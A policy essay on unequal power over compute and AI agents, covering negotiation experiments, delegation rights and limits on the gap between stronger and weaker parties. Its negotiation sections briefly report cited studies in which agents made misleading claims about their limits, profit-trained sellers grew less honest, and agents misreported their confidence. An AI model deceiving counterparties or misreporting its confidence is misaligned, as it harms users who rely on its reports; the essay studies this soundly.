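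A provider might also withdraw Maria's share, just as Vasanti's brothers could call in their loan at any time. One response is to publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can keep a copy. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Meta said it was publishing the weights of a model called Muse Glimmer and would also publish those of a version of the larger Muse Spark 1.2. Nobody can take back a model that Maria has already downloaded, but she still needs compute to run it, and a better model may come out that she can't download.

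Another reply is to make the share a legal entitlement. Weeks compares having such an entitlement to being a citizen, and relying on a company to being a customer. Weeks points to Norway's oil fund, which has a mandate from parliament that no company can cancel by changing its terms of service. Parliament can change the mandate, but Norwegians can vote against the politicians who do.

Providers can reduce the value of a share without withdrawing it. A company that promised everyone a million tokens could keep its promise with an outdated model. It could also read what people wrote, or refuse to help them criticize the company. Meta would still be setting the terms even if they were as good as the ones Zuckerberg promises: a private mode that even Meta can't see into, and agents that pursue their users' goals rather than Meta's.

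Frazier's solution is to let people take their tokens to another provider, so that Maria can choose an AI model as she chooses a bank. He objects to Altman's universal basic compute because it would leave a single company in control. Competition would make it harder for any one provider to mistreat her, but it would protect her less because the providers largely depend on the same few owners of data centres. OpenAI rents compute mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google.

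### Who owns the data centres?

This dependence is the main concern of the legal scholar Ellen Goodman (2026) in *Zuckerberg’s AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute*. She argues that control over compute is a tool of domination, and that giving everyone an agent does not change who controls it. Under Zuckerberg's plan, people would direct their agents, but the technology companies that own the machines running them would decide how much compute to build, how much to use for self-improving AI and how much to leave for everyone else.

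Zuckerberg could reply that the owners of compute compete, so no single company decides for everyone. Competition does protect people, and it would protect them more if they could easily move their data and agents between companies. But people who rely on AI could still make the labour republicans' complaint, because they would have to depend on one of the owners even if they could choose which.

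Goodman borrows her remedy from the regulation of telephone networks and other utilities. The government could forbid the owners of compute to discriminate between customers and make them common carriers, which must serve everyone on fair terms. She credits the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool with seeing, in 1984, that people's freedom to use a technology may require regulating the infrastructure it runs on.

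Such rules would work like the court that protected Helen from Victor, because they would restrict what the owners could do with their compute without taking any of it away. But a cap on compute would reduce the concentration. Common carriage would also not reduce the gaps between customers. Amazon could no longer use the fact that Maria's landlord was a bigger customer as a reason to turn her away, but the landlord could still buy a thousand times as much compute as Maria on the same terms.

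## Does an AI agent protect someone whose counterpart has a better one?

With enough tokens, Maria could have an AI agent negotiate her rent. Her landlord would probably have an agent too, and it might be better. Several experiments have tested what happens when AI agents of unequal ability bargain for people.

The most realistic study is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). For a week, 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office let AI agents buy and sell their belongings. Claude first interviewed each employee about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and how they liked to negotiate. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals, and nobody could step in once trading began.

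Anthropic ran four versions of this market at the same time. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Employees actually exchanged goods in only one of the all-Opus markets, where agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees learned how the markets differed only after completing a survey about the results.

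Anthropic compared sales of the same item and estimates that sellers with Opus agents got $2.68 more than sellers with Haiku agents, and that buyers with Opus agents paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12, so each difference was about a fifth of a typical price. In one case, the same seller sold the same broken bicycle to the same buyer for $65 with an Opus agent and $38 with a Haiku agent. People with Opus agents also completed about two more deals each.

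These estimates imply that the price would hardly change if both sides upgraded. If a buyer and seller both start with Haiku and only the buyer switches to Opus, the price falls by $2.45. If the seller then switches too, the price rises by $2.68, ending 23 cents above where it started. In terms of price, then, Opus was useful mainly because the other side had something worse, which makes a good bargaining agent a positional good.

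Sellers with Opus agents received $24.18 on average from buyers with Haiku agents and $18.63 from buyers with Opus agents. The $5.55 difference is more than twice the estimated effect of the buyer's model. The two averages cover different items, so part of the difference probably reflects what people bought rather than how well their agents bargained.

The participants didn't seem to notice any of this. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they gave Opus deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Among the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. With so few people, that split could easily be due to chance, but a real preference could also have gone undetected. If having enough just means being content, the people with Haiku had enough, even though they got worse prices.

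They also could not have made up for a weaker model by telling it to be tougher, because aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or on what buyers paid.

The experiment has limits. The participants were volunteers who worked for the company that made both models, and they traded mostly cheap items with colleagues. No business was trying to exploit them. The estimates may also be too high if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities. Since nobody traded without an agent, the experiment can't show whether having Haiku was better than having no agent.

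### The same agent against a stronger one

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had found a similar pattern with older models. Its agents bargained over electronics, vehicles and real estate. When a strong model sold to a weaker one, the buyer paid 1 to 2% more than a strong buyer would have. When a strong model bought from a weaker one, the seller received 7 to 14% less. The real estate raised the average price to about $1.4 million, so 2% came to nearly $30,000.

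Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, provide the clearest test of whether an agent does worse when only its opponent improves. In their simulation, a buyer and a seller negotiate how much of a product to trade and for what payment. One series of negotiations paired OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with the smaller GPT-5-mini. The table gives the buyer's average share of the joint profit:

| | Seller uses GPT-5-mini | Seller uses GPT-5.2 |
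|---|---|---|
| Buyer uses GPT-5-mini | 41.9% | 35.2% |
| Buyer uses GPT-5.2 | 52.3% | 37.9% |

Suppose Maria would pay up to $4,000 a month for her taqueria's premises, and her landlord would accept as little as $3,000. If they divided the $1,000 between these limits as the agents did, Maria would pay $3,581 when both used GPT-5-mini. If the landlord switched to GPT-5.2, she would pay $3,648, even though her own agent hadn't changed. If she then switched too, her rent would fall only to $3,621.

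The harm from delay affected the split of profit more than the choice of model did. Liang and Xu told each agent how much delay would hurt both sides. In the negotiations between the two OpenAI models, buyers got about 67% of the profit when delay mainly hurt the seller, but about 26% when it mainly hurt the buyer. So Maria might gain more from having savings or another place to move to than from having a better agent.

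An agent needs to recognize when a contract would leave its user worse off than no contract at all, and this skill doesn't depend so much on the opponent. When two copies of the same model negotiated, they agreed to a contract that lost one side money 19.2% of the time in the weakest group of models, 0.6% of the time in the middle group, and never in the strongest. Liang and Xu recommend checking every contract automatically before accepting it. This check would protect Maria from paying more than $4,000, however good the landlord's agent was, but not from paying $3,990.

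### Knowing more without gaining by it

Two studies from May 2026 seem more encouraging for the weaker side. In both, the two sides used the same model, but one side sometimes had more information.

In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), AI agents bargained over cheap goods such as rice and soap. If a seller would accept $1 for a bag of rice and the buyer would pay up to $2, the available gain is the $1 difference. Across five models, agents that knew both limits got on average only 28 to 42% of the gain from opponents that knew only their own, although the extra information should have let them get most of it. The uninformed agent tended to start with an ambitious offer, and the informed agent moved towards it. Informed agents also made misleading claims about their own limits, but this didn't get them a better price.

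In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* by Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), agents negotiated the sale of a car, including price, colour, warranty and delivery date. On a scale from 0 (the worst acceptable deal) to 1 (the ideal deal), sellers averaged 0.45 when neither side knew the other's priorities. When sellers received a ranked list of what the buyer wanted, their average fell to 0.40, while the buyers' average rose from 0.65 to 0.72. The sellers' written reasoning showed that they understood the list, but they used it to accommodate the buyer without asking for enough in return.

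These results don't show that people are safe from an opponent with a more capable agent, because the informed agents had better information but used the same model as their opponents. An agent that knows Maria would pay up to $4,000 still needs the capability to use that fact, by choosing a good opening offer, holding out and getting something back for each concession. In Anthropic's market, Opus agents did better than Haiku agents without having any special information.

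A company could have both advantages. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model to bargain by rewarding it for profit, then gave it the buyer's limit and tested it as a seller. The average price rose by 35% or 47% of the available gain, depending on the training method. With the second method, it rose above the buyer's limit, so buyers lost money on average. The trained sellers were also less honest. So the informed side may have failed to profit only because nobody had trained the models to bargain.

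### Availability, quality and quantity

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three dimensions of unequal access to AI agents. Availability is whether a person can use an agent at all, which depends on things like its price, the languages it works in and the user's skills. Quality includes how intelligent, fast and reliable the agent is, which other systems it can use, and how it tends to behave. Quantity is how many agents a person can run.

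Guaranteeing everyone an agent doesn't guarantee that the agents will be equally good. Anthropic's experiment shows how people can lose out because their agent is worse, even when everyone has one. Agents that run on the same model can also differ in quality. For example, Rosa's agent could be as intelligent as the city's but unable to open the records that the city's agent uses.

The number of agents matters too. Suppose the landlord wants to evict Maria, and an agent searching her lease has a 10% chance of finding a legal ground. If twenty agents search independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 88%. But Sharp and colleagues note that extra agents add less when they are very similar. If all twenty overlooked the same clause, the landlord would have gained nothing by using twenty agents instead of one. Several weaker agents can also outperform one stronger agent, so Maria might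 be able to make up for having weaker agents by using more of them, if she could afford to.

People with no other help are likely to depend most on their agents, which makes them more vulnerable to errors and interruptions. A rich tenant whose agent fails can call a lawyer, but Maria may miss the deadline if hers fails.

Sharp and colleagues describe one possible policy as "universal basic agency". It treats access to agents as a primary good in Rawls's sense, something useful to people whatever their aims. The policy sets a minimum for quality as well as access: everyone would be entitled to agents good enough to be effective, even if other people had better agents or more of them. But an agent's effectiveness in a negotiation depends partly on the other side's agent, and the three-part framework includes no standard for which gaps in quality or quantity are acceptable.

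### Better off than with no agent

Even a mediocre agent may be a great improvement for someone who would otherwise have no help. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, argue that agents could give ordinary people the kinds of help that lawyers, brokers and personal assistants now provide mainly to the wealthy. An agent could challenge an unfair charge, compare contracts, deal with complicated paperwork, or find other customers with the same complaint so they could act together. Pattison and colleagues draw on a 2025 paper in which Sayash Kapoor, Noam Kolt and Seth Lazar call for "agent advocates" that serve their users instead of the platforms.

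AI agents could narrow existing gaps in power while creating a new one between people with better and worse agents. If Maria now has no legal help and her landlord has a lawyer, giving them both agents might make them more evenly matched, even if the landlord's agent were better. Pattison and colleagues accept that people with weaker agents may lose out, but leave open whether this is worse than the inequalities that already exist.

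There is some evidence that an agent can remain useful after the other side responds. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, simulated a car rental market in which AI models played the customers, their assistants and the rental companies. The companies charged customers for an extra unless they cancelled it online in advance. In preliminary tests, customers cancelled in time in 36% of rentals on their own and in 97% when an assistant could do it for them.

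Customers with assistants saved $13.70 a day when the companies couldn't change their prices or fees, and $8.70 when the companies could. More than two-fifths of the $8.70 came from customers who would otherwise have failed to book a car and had to take expensive taxis. Customers without assistants were not detectably worse off.

The amounts may not carry over to real people, because the simulated customers read the terms on about 82% of days and hardly any real customers do. But the results suggest why an agent can be worth having even when the other side is stronger. Every customer can finish a booking or meet a deadline, so one customer's success needn't come at another's expense.

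An agent can also leave its user worse off than having no agent. Some of the weaker buying agents that Zhu and colleagues tested revealed their budgets to the seller and then paid more than the list price, which a person could have avoided by checking the price. *The Confidence Game* (2026) calculates that people who believe agents that misreport their confidence lose, on average, 68% of what they would have gained from honest reports. If none of the agents is capable of the task, the loss is more than five times the potential gain, so these users would do much better without an agent.

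Even a good agent may only limit the damage from everyone else having one. Suppose Maria would pay $3,800 a month if only her landlord had an agent, and $3,648 if they both did. Her agent saves her $152 a month. But if they would have agreed on $3,600 before either had an agent, she now pays $48 more than she would have then, and giving up her agent would raise her rent to $3,800. Like the labourer's linen shirt, the agent has become something she needs because other people have one.

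Maria is better off with an agent than without one, but her saving depends on how good the landlord's agent is, so she could save less if he upgrades. A legal limit on rent increases would protect her more reliably, because it restricts what even the best agent can obtain.

### A baseline, a match or a right to delegate

One remedy is to guarantee everyone a baseline agent, by providing a public one or subsidizing private ones. This would work best for tasks with a fixed standard, such as filling in a form, spotting a mistake or refusing a contract that would lose money. For bargaining, the government would have to keep improving the baseline as other people's agents improved. It could test the baseline agent by having it negotiate with the best commercial agents, since testing it alone wouldn't show whether the gap had grown. Sharp and colleagues also warn that relying on a single provider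 could lock people in and weaken competition.

Pattison and colleagues briefly mention another remedy, which is to give agents credentials so that they deal only with agents of similar capability. This would in effect limit the gap in each transaction. It would be hard to apply because agents with similar general abilities can bargain very differently. Liang and Xu also paired the top models of different companies, and when Alibaba's Qwen3-Max sold to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the buyer got 79% of the profit. The credentials would have to be based on how well agents negotiate, including against models from other companies.

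Matching could also exclude the people it was meant to protect. If landlords with excellent agents could deal only with tenants who had excellent agents, Maria might not find anywhere to rent. To prevent this, the rule would need to make the landlord use a weaker agent or lend Maria a better one. It would also have to cover the number of agents each side uses, since the landlord could have a hundred agents prepare a strategy and then send a matched one to negotiate.

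A third remedy is a right to delegate. An agent can't help its user cancel a subscription or compare prices on a website that blocks it. Amazon, for example, restricts automated access in its terms of service and has sued the AI company Perplexity over Perplexity's shopping agent. Pattison and colleagues propose that people ordinarily be allowed to use an agent for anything they may do on a platform themselves. The agent would have to identify itself as authorized, and the platform could restrict it only as much as needed to prevent concrete harms.

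*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) defines such a right more narrowly. The user must be able to revoke the agent's authority at any time, and the agent must act as the user's representative and do only what the user is allowed to do. The paper uses an economic model to compare three arrangements. If platforms can block agents at will, users and developers invest too little in agents, because a platform could later shut them out or demand a large part of the gains. If users can always delegate, developers have too little reason to prevent harm to others. Under the third arrangement, if an agent meets standards for security, privacy and accountability, a platform may not refuse it just because it is automated.

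The right would need to cover more than outright bans, because a company that had to admit agents could still choose procedures they couldn't complete. In Huang and Xiao's rental simulation, the assistants' success rate fell to 13% or less when a company accepted cancellations only by phone.

The right to delegate would help people with weak agents against platforms that would prefer customers without agents. It would help them less against other users, who would have the same right and might have better agents. If Rosa and another applicant both had agents watching for the city's last accessible apartment, both agents could apply, and the applicant with the faster agent might get it.

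## What would a limit on the gap look like, and what would it cost?

Giving every applicant an agent doesn't stop the fastest agent from getting the apartment. A city that objected to this could limit how much better one applicant's agent may be than another's, but limits have drawbacks too.

In 1762, the Genevan philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau combined a minimum with several limits. He wanted every citizen to have an equal vote on the laws. Wealth could be unequal, but nobody should be rich enough to buy another citizen or so poor that he had to sell himself. Nobody should have enough power to use violence outside the law.

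Rousseau's minimum and maximum depend on each other because buying a vote takes both someone rich enough to buy it and someone poor enough to sell it. Suppose a town has 1,001 voters, and the poorest 501 would each sell their vote for $100. Anyone with $50,100 to spare could buy the election. If a higher minimum income raised the price of a vote to $10,000, buying the election would cost $5.01 million. Some people could then safely be richer than before, but the minimum would no longer protect the town once somebody had $5.01 million to spare.

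Some of Rousseau's contemporaries thought this kind of equality was impossible to maintain. He answered that because circumstances always tend to destroy equality, laws should always tend to preserve it.

### Robeyns on having too much

The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns gave the idea of an upper limit its modern name, limitarianism. In *Having Too Much*, Robeyns (2023) argues that nobody should have more money than they need to flourish fully, and calls anything above that amount surplus money. Citizens would decide together what a flourishing life requires, then work out what it costs, which might be €200,000 a year.

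This is a cap, because the line doesn't depend on how much others have. Robeyns rejects definitions such as "the richest tenth". If Sweden found oil and gave every citizen an extra €20,000 a year, the same number of people would be rich under that definition as before. A starving refugee could also qualify as rich for owning the only knife in the camp. But the line can differ between countries and periods, as people's ideas of a flourishing life do.

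Robeyns leaves open whether being rich is bad in itself. One of her arguments is that surplus money would do far more good if governments spent it on urgent needs, such as extreme poverty. Her democratic argument draws on Christiano's account of how money becomes political power. Rich people can finance politicians who then owe them favours, and influence who gets to run. They can buy newspapers and fund think tanks. They can also threaten to move their firms abroad if voters choose policies they dislike. People with surplus money give up almost nothing by spending it on politics, because they already have everything they need to flourish.

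The argument explains why the rich can easily spend money on politics, but it doesn't show that money becomes politically dangerous once someone has enough for a fully flourishing life. A landlord with €150,000 a year might dominate a village council, while swaying a national election could take hundreds of millions. The line also applies only to individuals, so a company could have an enormous budget as long as none of its shareholders was rich.

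### Does a floor already imply a ceiling?

Hickey (2023), in *Sufficiency, Limits, and Multi-Threshold Views*, argues that people who believe in a floor should also accept a ceiling, and vice versa. Both of Robeyns's arguments for a ceiling appeal to the fact that some people don't have enough, whether of basic goods or of political power. Sufficientarians say what people are owed but often not who owes it, and a ceiling helps identify who should pay. A ceiling also lets them object when one person has $15,000, just above the floor, and another has $1 million, without objecting to a gap between $60,000 and $65,000.

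The negative thesis, that inequalities above the threshold do not matter to justice, seems to rule this out. Hickey replies that the thesis is about a world where everyone has enough, whereas Robeyns proposed her limit for a world where many people don't. That makes the two views compatible for now, but it gives no reason to keep the ceiling once everyone has reached the floor. Alternatively, Hickey suggests replacing the negative thesis with Shields's shift thesis.

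Hickey also suggests, more tentatively, that any floor implies a ceiling when resources are limited. If ten people share 30 units and each is entitled to at least 2, any nine of them must have at least 18 between them, which leaves at most 12 for the tenth.

This ceiling is weak because it rises with the total. If technology raised the total to 300 units, one person could have 282 while the others had 2 each, and the largest possible gap would grow from 6:1 to 141:1. A gap that large might be harmless if the units were food, but not if they were armed guards.

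If each person needs at least a third of what the strongest person has, nobody can have more than 7.5 of the 30 units, which leaves 2.5 for each of the others. If the total rises to 300, the ceiling is 75 and the others have 25 each, so the ratio stays at three to one. A fixed floor also implies a ceiling, but one that lets the ratio grow as the total rises. If enough means equal, as Hickey accepts it may for votes, the floor and the ceiling are the same.

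### Five kinds of limit

Besides a cap on what anyone may have, a law could set a maximum ratio between two parties' power, or stop people from converting one kind of power into another. It could also divide power among rival bodies, or make the party that is ahead wait before using a new capability or share it with others. Only the maximum ratio is strictly a limit on the gap, but the others can narrow the gap or make it matter less.

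One American export rule contains both a cap and a ratio. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how the US government decides whether companies may sell certain AI chips to China. Before the rule was issued in January 2026, officials presumed that they would refuse. Under the rule, they consider each case on its merits if the chip stays below fixed limits on processing performance and memory speed, as Nvidia's H200 does. The seller must also certify that it will ship no more than half as many of these chips to China and Macau as it ships to customers for use in the United States.

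This ratio holds back the weaker side by keeping America's lead in H200s at two to one or more, and the bureau says openly that it wants to preserve American leadership in AI. An egalitarian limit on the gap would hold back the stronger side instead, for example by forbidding any company to own more than twice as much compute as its nearest competitor.

The effect of a limit also depends on what the ratio counts. The American rule compares shipments of a single product, so it doesn't count the chips China makes for itself or the better chips that stay in the United States. Even a two-to-one limit on all chips would allow a 20-to-1 gap in capability if the side with more chips also had software that got ten times as much out of each one.

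The American political theorist Michael Walzer worries less about inequality within one area of life than about advantages that spread from one area to another. One citizen may win an office that another wanted, but the office shouldn't bring the winner better medical care or better schools for their children. He therefore wants to block certain exchanges. *Spheres of Justice #6* (2019), a blogger's summary of his chapter on money, lists things money shouldn't buy, including people, votes, officials' decisions and exemption from jury duty.

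Robeyns doubts that blocking exchanges of money for political power can protect political equality by itself. She discusses Dean Machin's proposal to make the super-rich choose between losing all their wealth above a certain level and losing some of their political rights. But someone who gave up the right to vote could still fund a think tank or talk privately to a minister they knew from school.

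AI makes this kind of limit harder to apply. A bribe is a deal between two people, which the law can forbid. But a company that has trained an AI system to persuade customers can use the same system to persuade voters without buying anything from anyone. Goodman's proposal would treat the owners of compute as common carriers, forbidding them to use their control of data centres to favour some customers over others. This is more practical because such favouritism is easier to observe.

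Sanders's bill would divide power over AI companies between a public commission and the other shareholders. Rousseau gave similar advice about factions. He disliked them, but thought a state with factions should have as many as possible and keep them from becoming unequal.

Dividing power can block good decisions along with bad ones. Suppose three bodies must all approve a proposal, and each approves 20% of harmful proposals and rejects 10% of good ones. If they judge independently, 0.8% of harmful proposals get through, but 27% of good ones fail. If all three relied on the same AI system for advice, they would tend to make the same mistakes, and many more harmful proposals would get through.

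A delay gives others time to catch up. Suppose AI systems become twice as capable every year and one company is two years ahead of its rival, so its systems are four times as capable. If the company has to wait a year before using each new system, the gap between the systems in use falls to two to one. The American export rule delays the weaker side instead, since it covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when the bureau published the rule.

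Sharing can close the gap faster than waiting. For example, Meta has promised to publish the weights of some of its models, but the promise is voluntary, so Meta can keep its next model to itself. A law requiring sharing would need exceptions for dangerous capabilities, such as finding ways into hospitals' computers, and those capabilities may give their owners the most power.

### Lost benefits and arbitrary lines

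A limit can reduce the money available to fund a minimum. According to Robeyns, most public economists think a top tax rate of about 70% raises the most revenue, whereas limitarianism, as a tax policy, means a 100% rate above a set line. Suppose people in a small country earn €10 billion above the line when the rate is 70%, so the government collects €7 billion. If they earned only €2 billion above it when the rate was 100%, the government would collect €2 billion and have €5 billion less to spend on the poor.

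Robeyns accepts that anyone who cares most about urgent needs should then prefer the lower rate. Her democratic argument still favours a 100% rate, because the purpose is to get rid of surplus money, not to collect it. A limit that protects poor people's political influence could therefore leave less money for their other needs. Robeyns hopes to reduce this conflict by encouraging people to work for esteem or enjoyment as well as money.

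*Why Limitarianism?* contends that large concentrations of wealth have no overall benefits in the world as it is. The same claim about compute would be hard to believe. If training a model that designs medicines takes 50 units of compute and no company may have more than 10, no company can train it alone. Five companies could pool their compute, or the law could leave one large data centre intact and divide control over it. Dividing control would avoid most of the loss, though decisions would take longer.

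Critics also complain that any upper limit is arbitrary. Hickey answers that sufficientarians already have to defend one threshold, so a second adds no new kind of difficulty. He also argues that a legal line can be reasonable even if nothing changes abruptly at that point. The first argument is a good reply to sufficientarians, but it won't persuade someone who rejects both thresholds. Neither argument makes the line easier to place, and a cap on compute set slightly too low could prevent the medicine model from existing.

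### Evasion and rivals abroad

People can get around limits, as British campaigners did with spending ceilings. A company could split in two on paper, or rent compute that it isn't allowed to own. The Bureau of Industry and Security anticipated some of this and requires Chinese buyers to screen their customers so that unauthorized users can't reach the chips remotely. Sellers have to list remote users based in China, Russia, Iran and several other places, and an independent American laboratory must test samples of the chips before export.

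A limit can be useful even if some evade it. If the law allows 10 units and a company secretly acquires 15, it still has far less than the 100 it might have had without the limit. Evasion matters more when a small lead decides the outcome, as in a race to be first with a new weapon.

A rival abroad may be able to ignore a limit without having to evade it. When the export rule came out, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) reported that David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, had said China was rejecting the H200. If China prefers to make its own chips, an American ratio can't control how many it has.

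The difficulty is greater for a country that limits its own companies. If it capped them at 100 units while a hostile state built 1,000, its citizens might be safer from the companies but less safe from the hostile state. It could raise the cap whenever the hostile state built more, but then the gap between companies and citizens would grow too. Such a country has more reason to divide control of its AI or restrict how companies use it, since neither has to reduce the total amount of AI it has. A strict cap would be much safer if the hostile state agreed to one as well and each could check that the other was complying.

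### The power to enforce a limit

Whoever enforces a limit on the gap may end up with more power than anyone else. Arneson (2016), in *On complex equality*, discusses Walzer's objection that trying to keep everyone's money equal leads to state tyranny. If a state is strong enough to do this, ambitious people will compete to control it instead of competing for money. Blocking exchanges such as bribes also takes enforcement, but it doesn't require the state to keep redistributing everyone's money.

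This is the guarantor problem, and a floor has it too. Suppose the most powerful company has 100 units of power. A government that guarantees everyone's security must be able to restrain that company, so it needs more than 100 units. If an early cap had kept every company at 10, a government with 25 could have restrained any two of them together. A limit can therefore reduce how much power the government needs.

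But this works only if the limit comes early enough. To cut a company from 100 units of power to 10, the government first needs more than 100, and it may not give up the extra afterwards. Even an early limit could fail if ten companies with 10 units each joined forces. Rousseau similarly argued that the more force a government needs to control its citizens, the more force the people need to control the government.

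### An employer and a worker

*Michael Walzer, Industrial Democracy, and Complex Equality* (Mayer, 2001) describes the distribution of power at work as the most pervasive injustice Walzer identifies. AI could make that distribution more unequal. Suppose Samir works in a warehouse where the company's AI systems measure his speed, recommend dismissals and negotiate pay. The company can devote 100 units of AI capacity to dealing with him, and he can afford 1 unit for an agent of his own.

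The company wants to dismiss Samir because a faulty scanner has made him look slow. His agent would need 5 units of AI capacity to find the fault, and a fair tribunal would then side with him. Samir and the company are also negotiating over $10,000 a year in pay. Each side's share of the money equals its share of the total capacity they use, as in the simple ratio form of a contest function.

A floor could guarantee Samir 10 units. A limit could bar the company from using more than four times his capacity when dealing with him. The last column of the table shows the result if the company's capacity grows tenfold.

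| Policy | Can Samir prove that the scanner was faulty? | His share of the $10,000 when the company has 100 units | His share when it has 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | No | $99 | $10 |
| Floor alone | Yes | $909 | $99 |
| Limit alone | No | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Both | Yes | $2,000 | $2,000 |

The floor saves Samir's job, because 10 units are enough to find the fault however much capacity the company has, but it does little for his pay once the company grows. The limit protects his pay but leaves him unable to find the fault, unless the company lends him capacity in order to be allowed to use more itself. If it lent him 20 of its 100 units, for example, it could use the other 80. Samir could then find the fault, but he would depend on a loan that the company could call in.

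With both policies, the company may use only 40 units against Samir, even if it has 1,000. It can use the rest to plan deliveries, so customers lose less than they would if the law capped the company's total at 40. But inspectors would find it harder to check what the company used its AI for than how much AI it had. The company could work out its negotiating strategy on a system that was supposedly planning deliveries.

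The exact sums depend on the assumption that capacity decides pay. Savings or another job offer might help Samir more than either policy, just as savings might help Maria more than a better agent. A ban on converting one kind of power into another could also help. For example, the law could let the company track workers to prevent accidents but forbid it to use the same data to estimate how little pay each would accept.

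None of these measures would give Samir a say in what the company's systems measure or when they recommend dismissal. That would require some form of industrial democracy, in which workers share control of the company. Workers could then refuse to let an AI system recommend dismissals, but they might also vote down a system that would have detected the faulty scanner.
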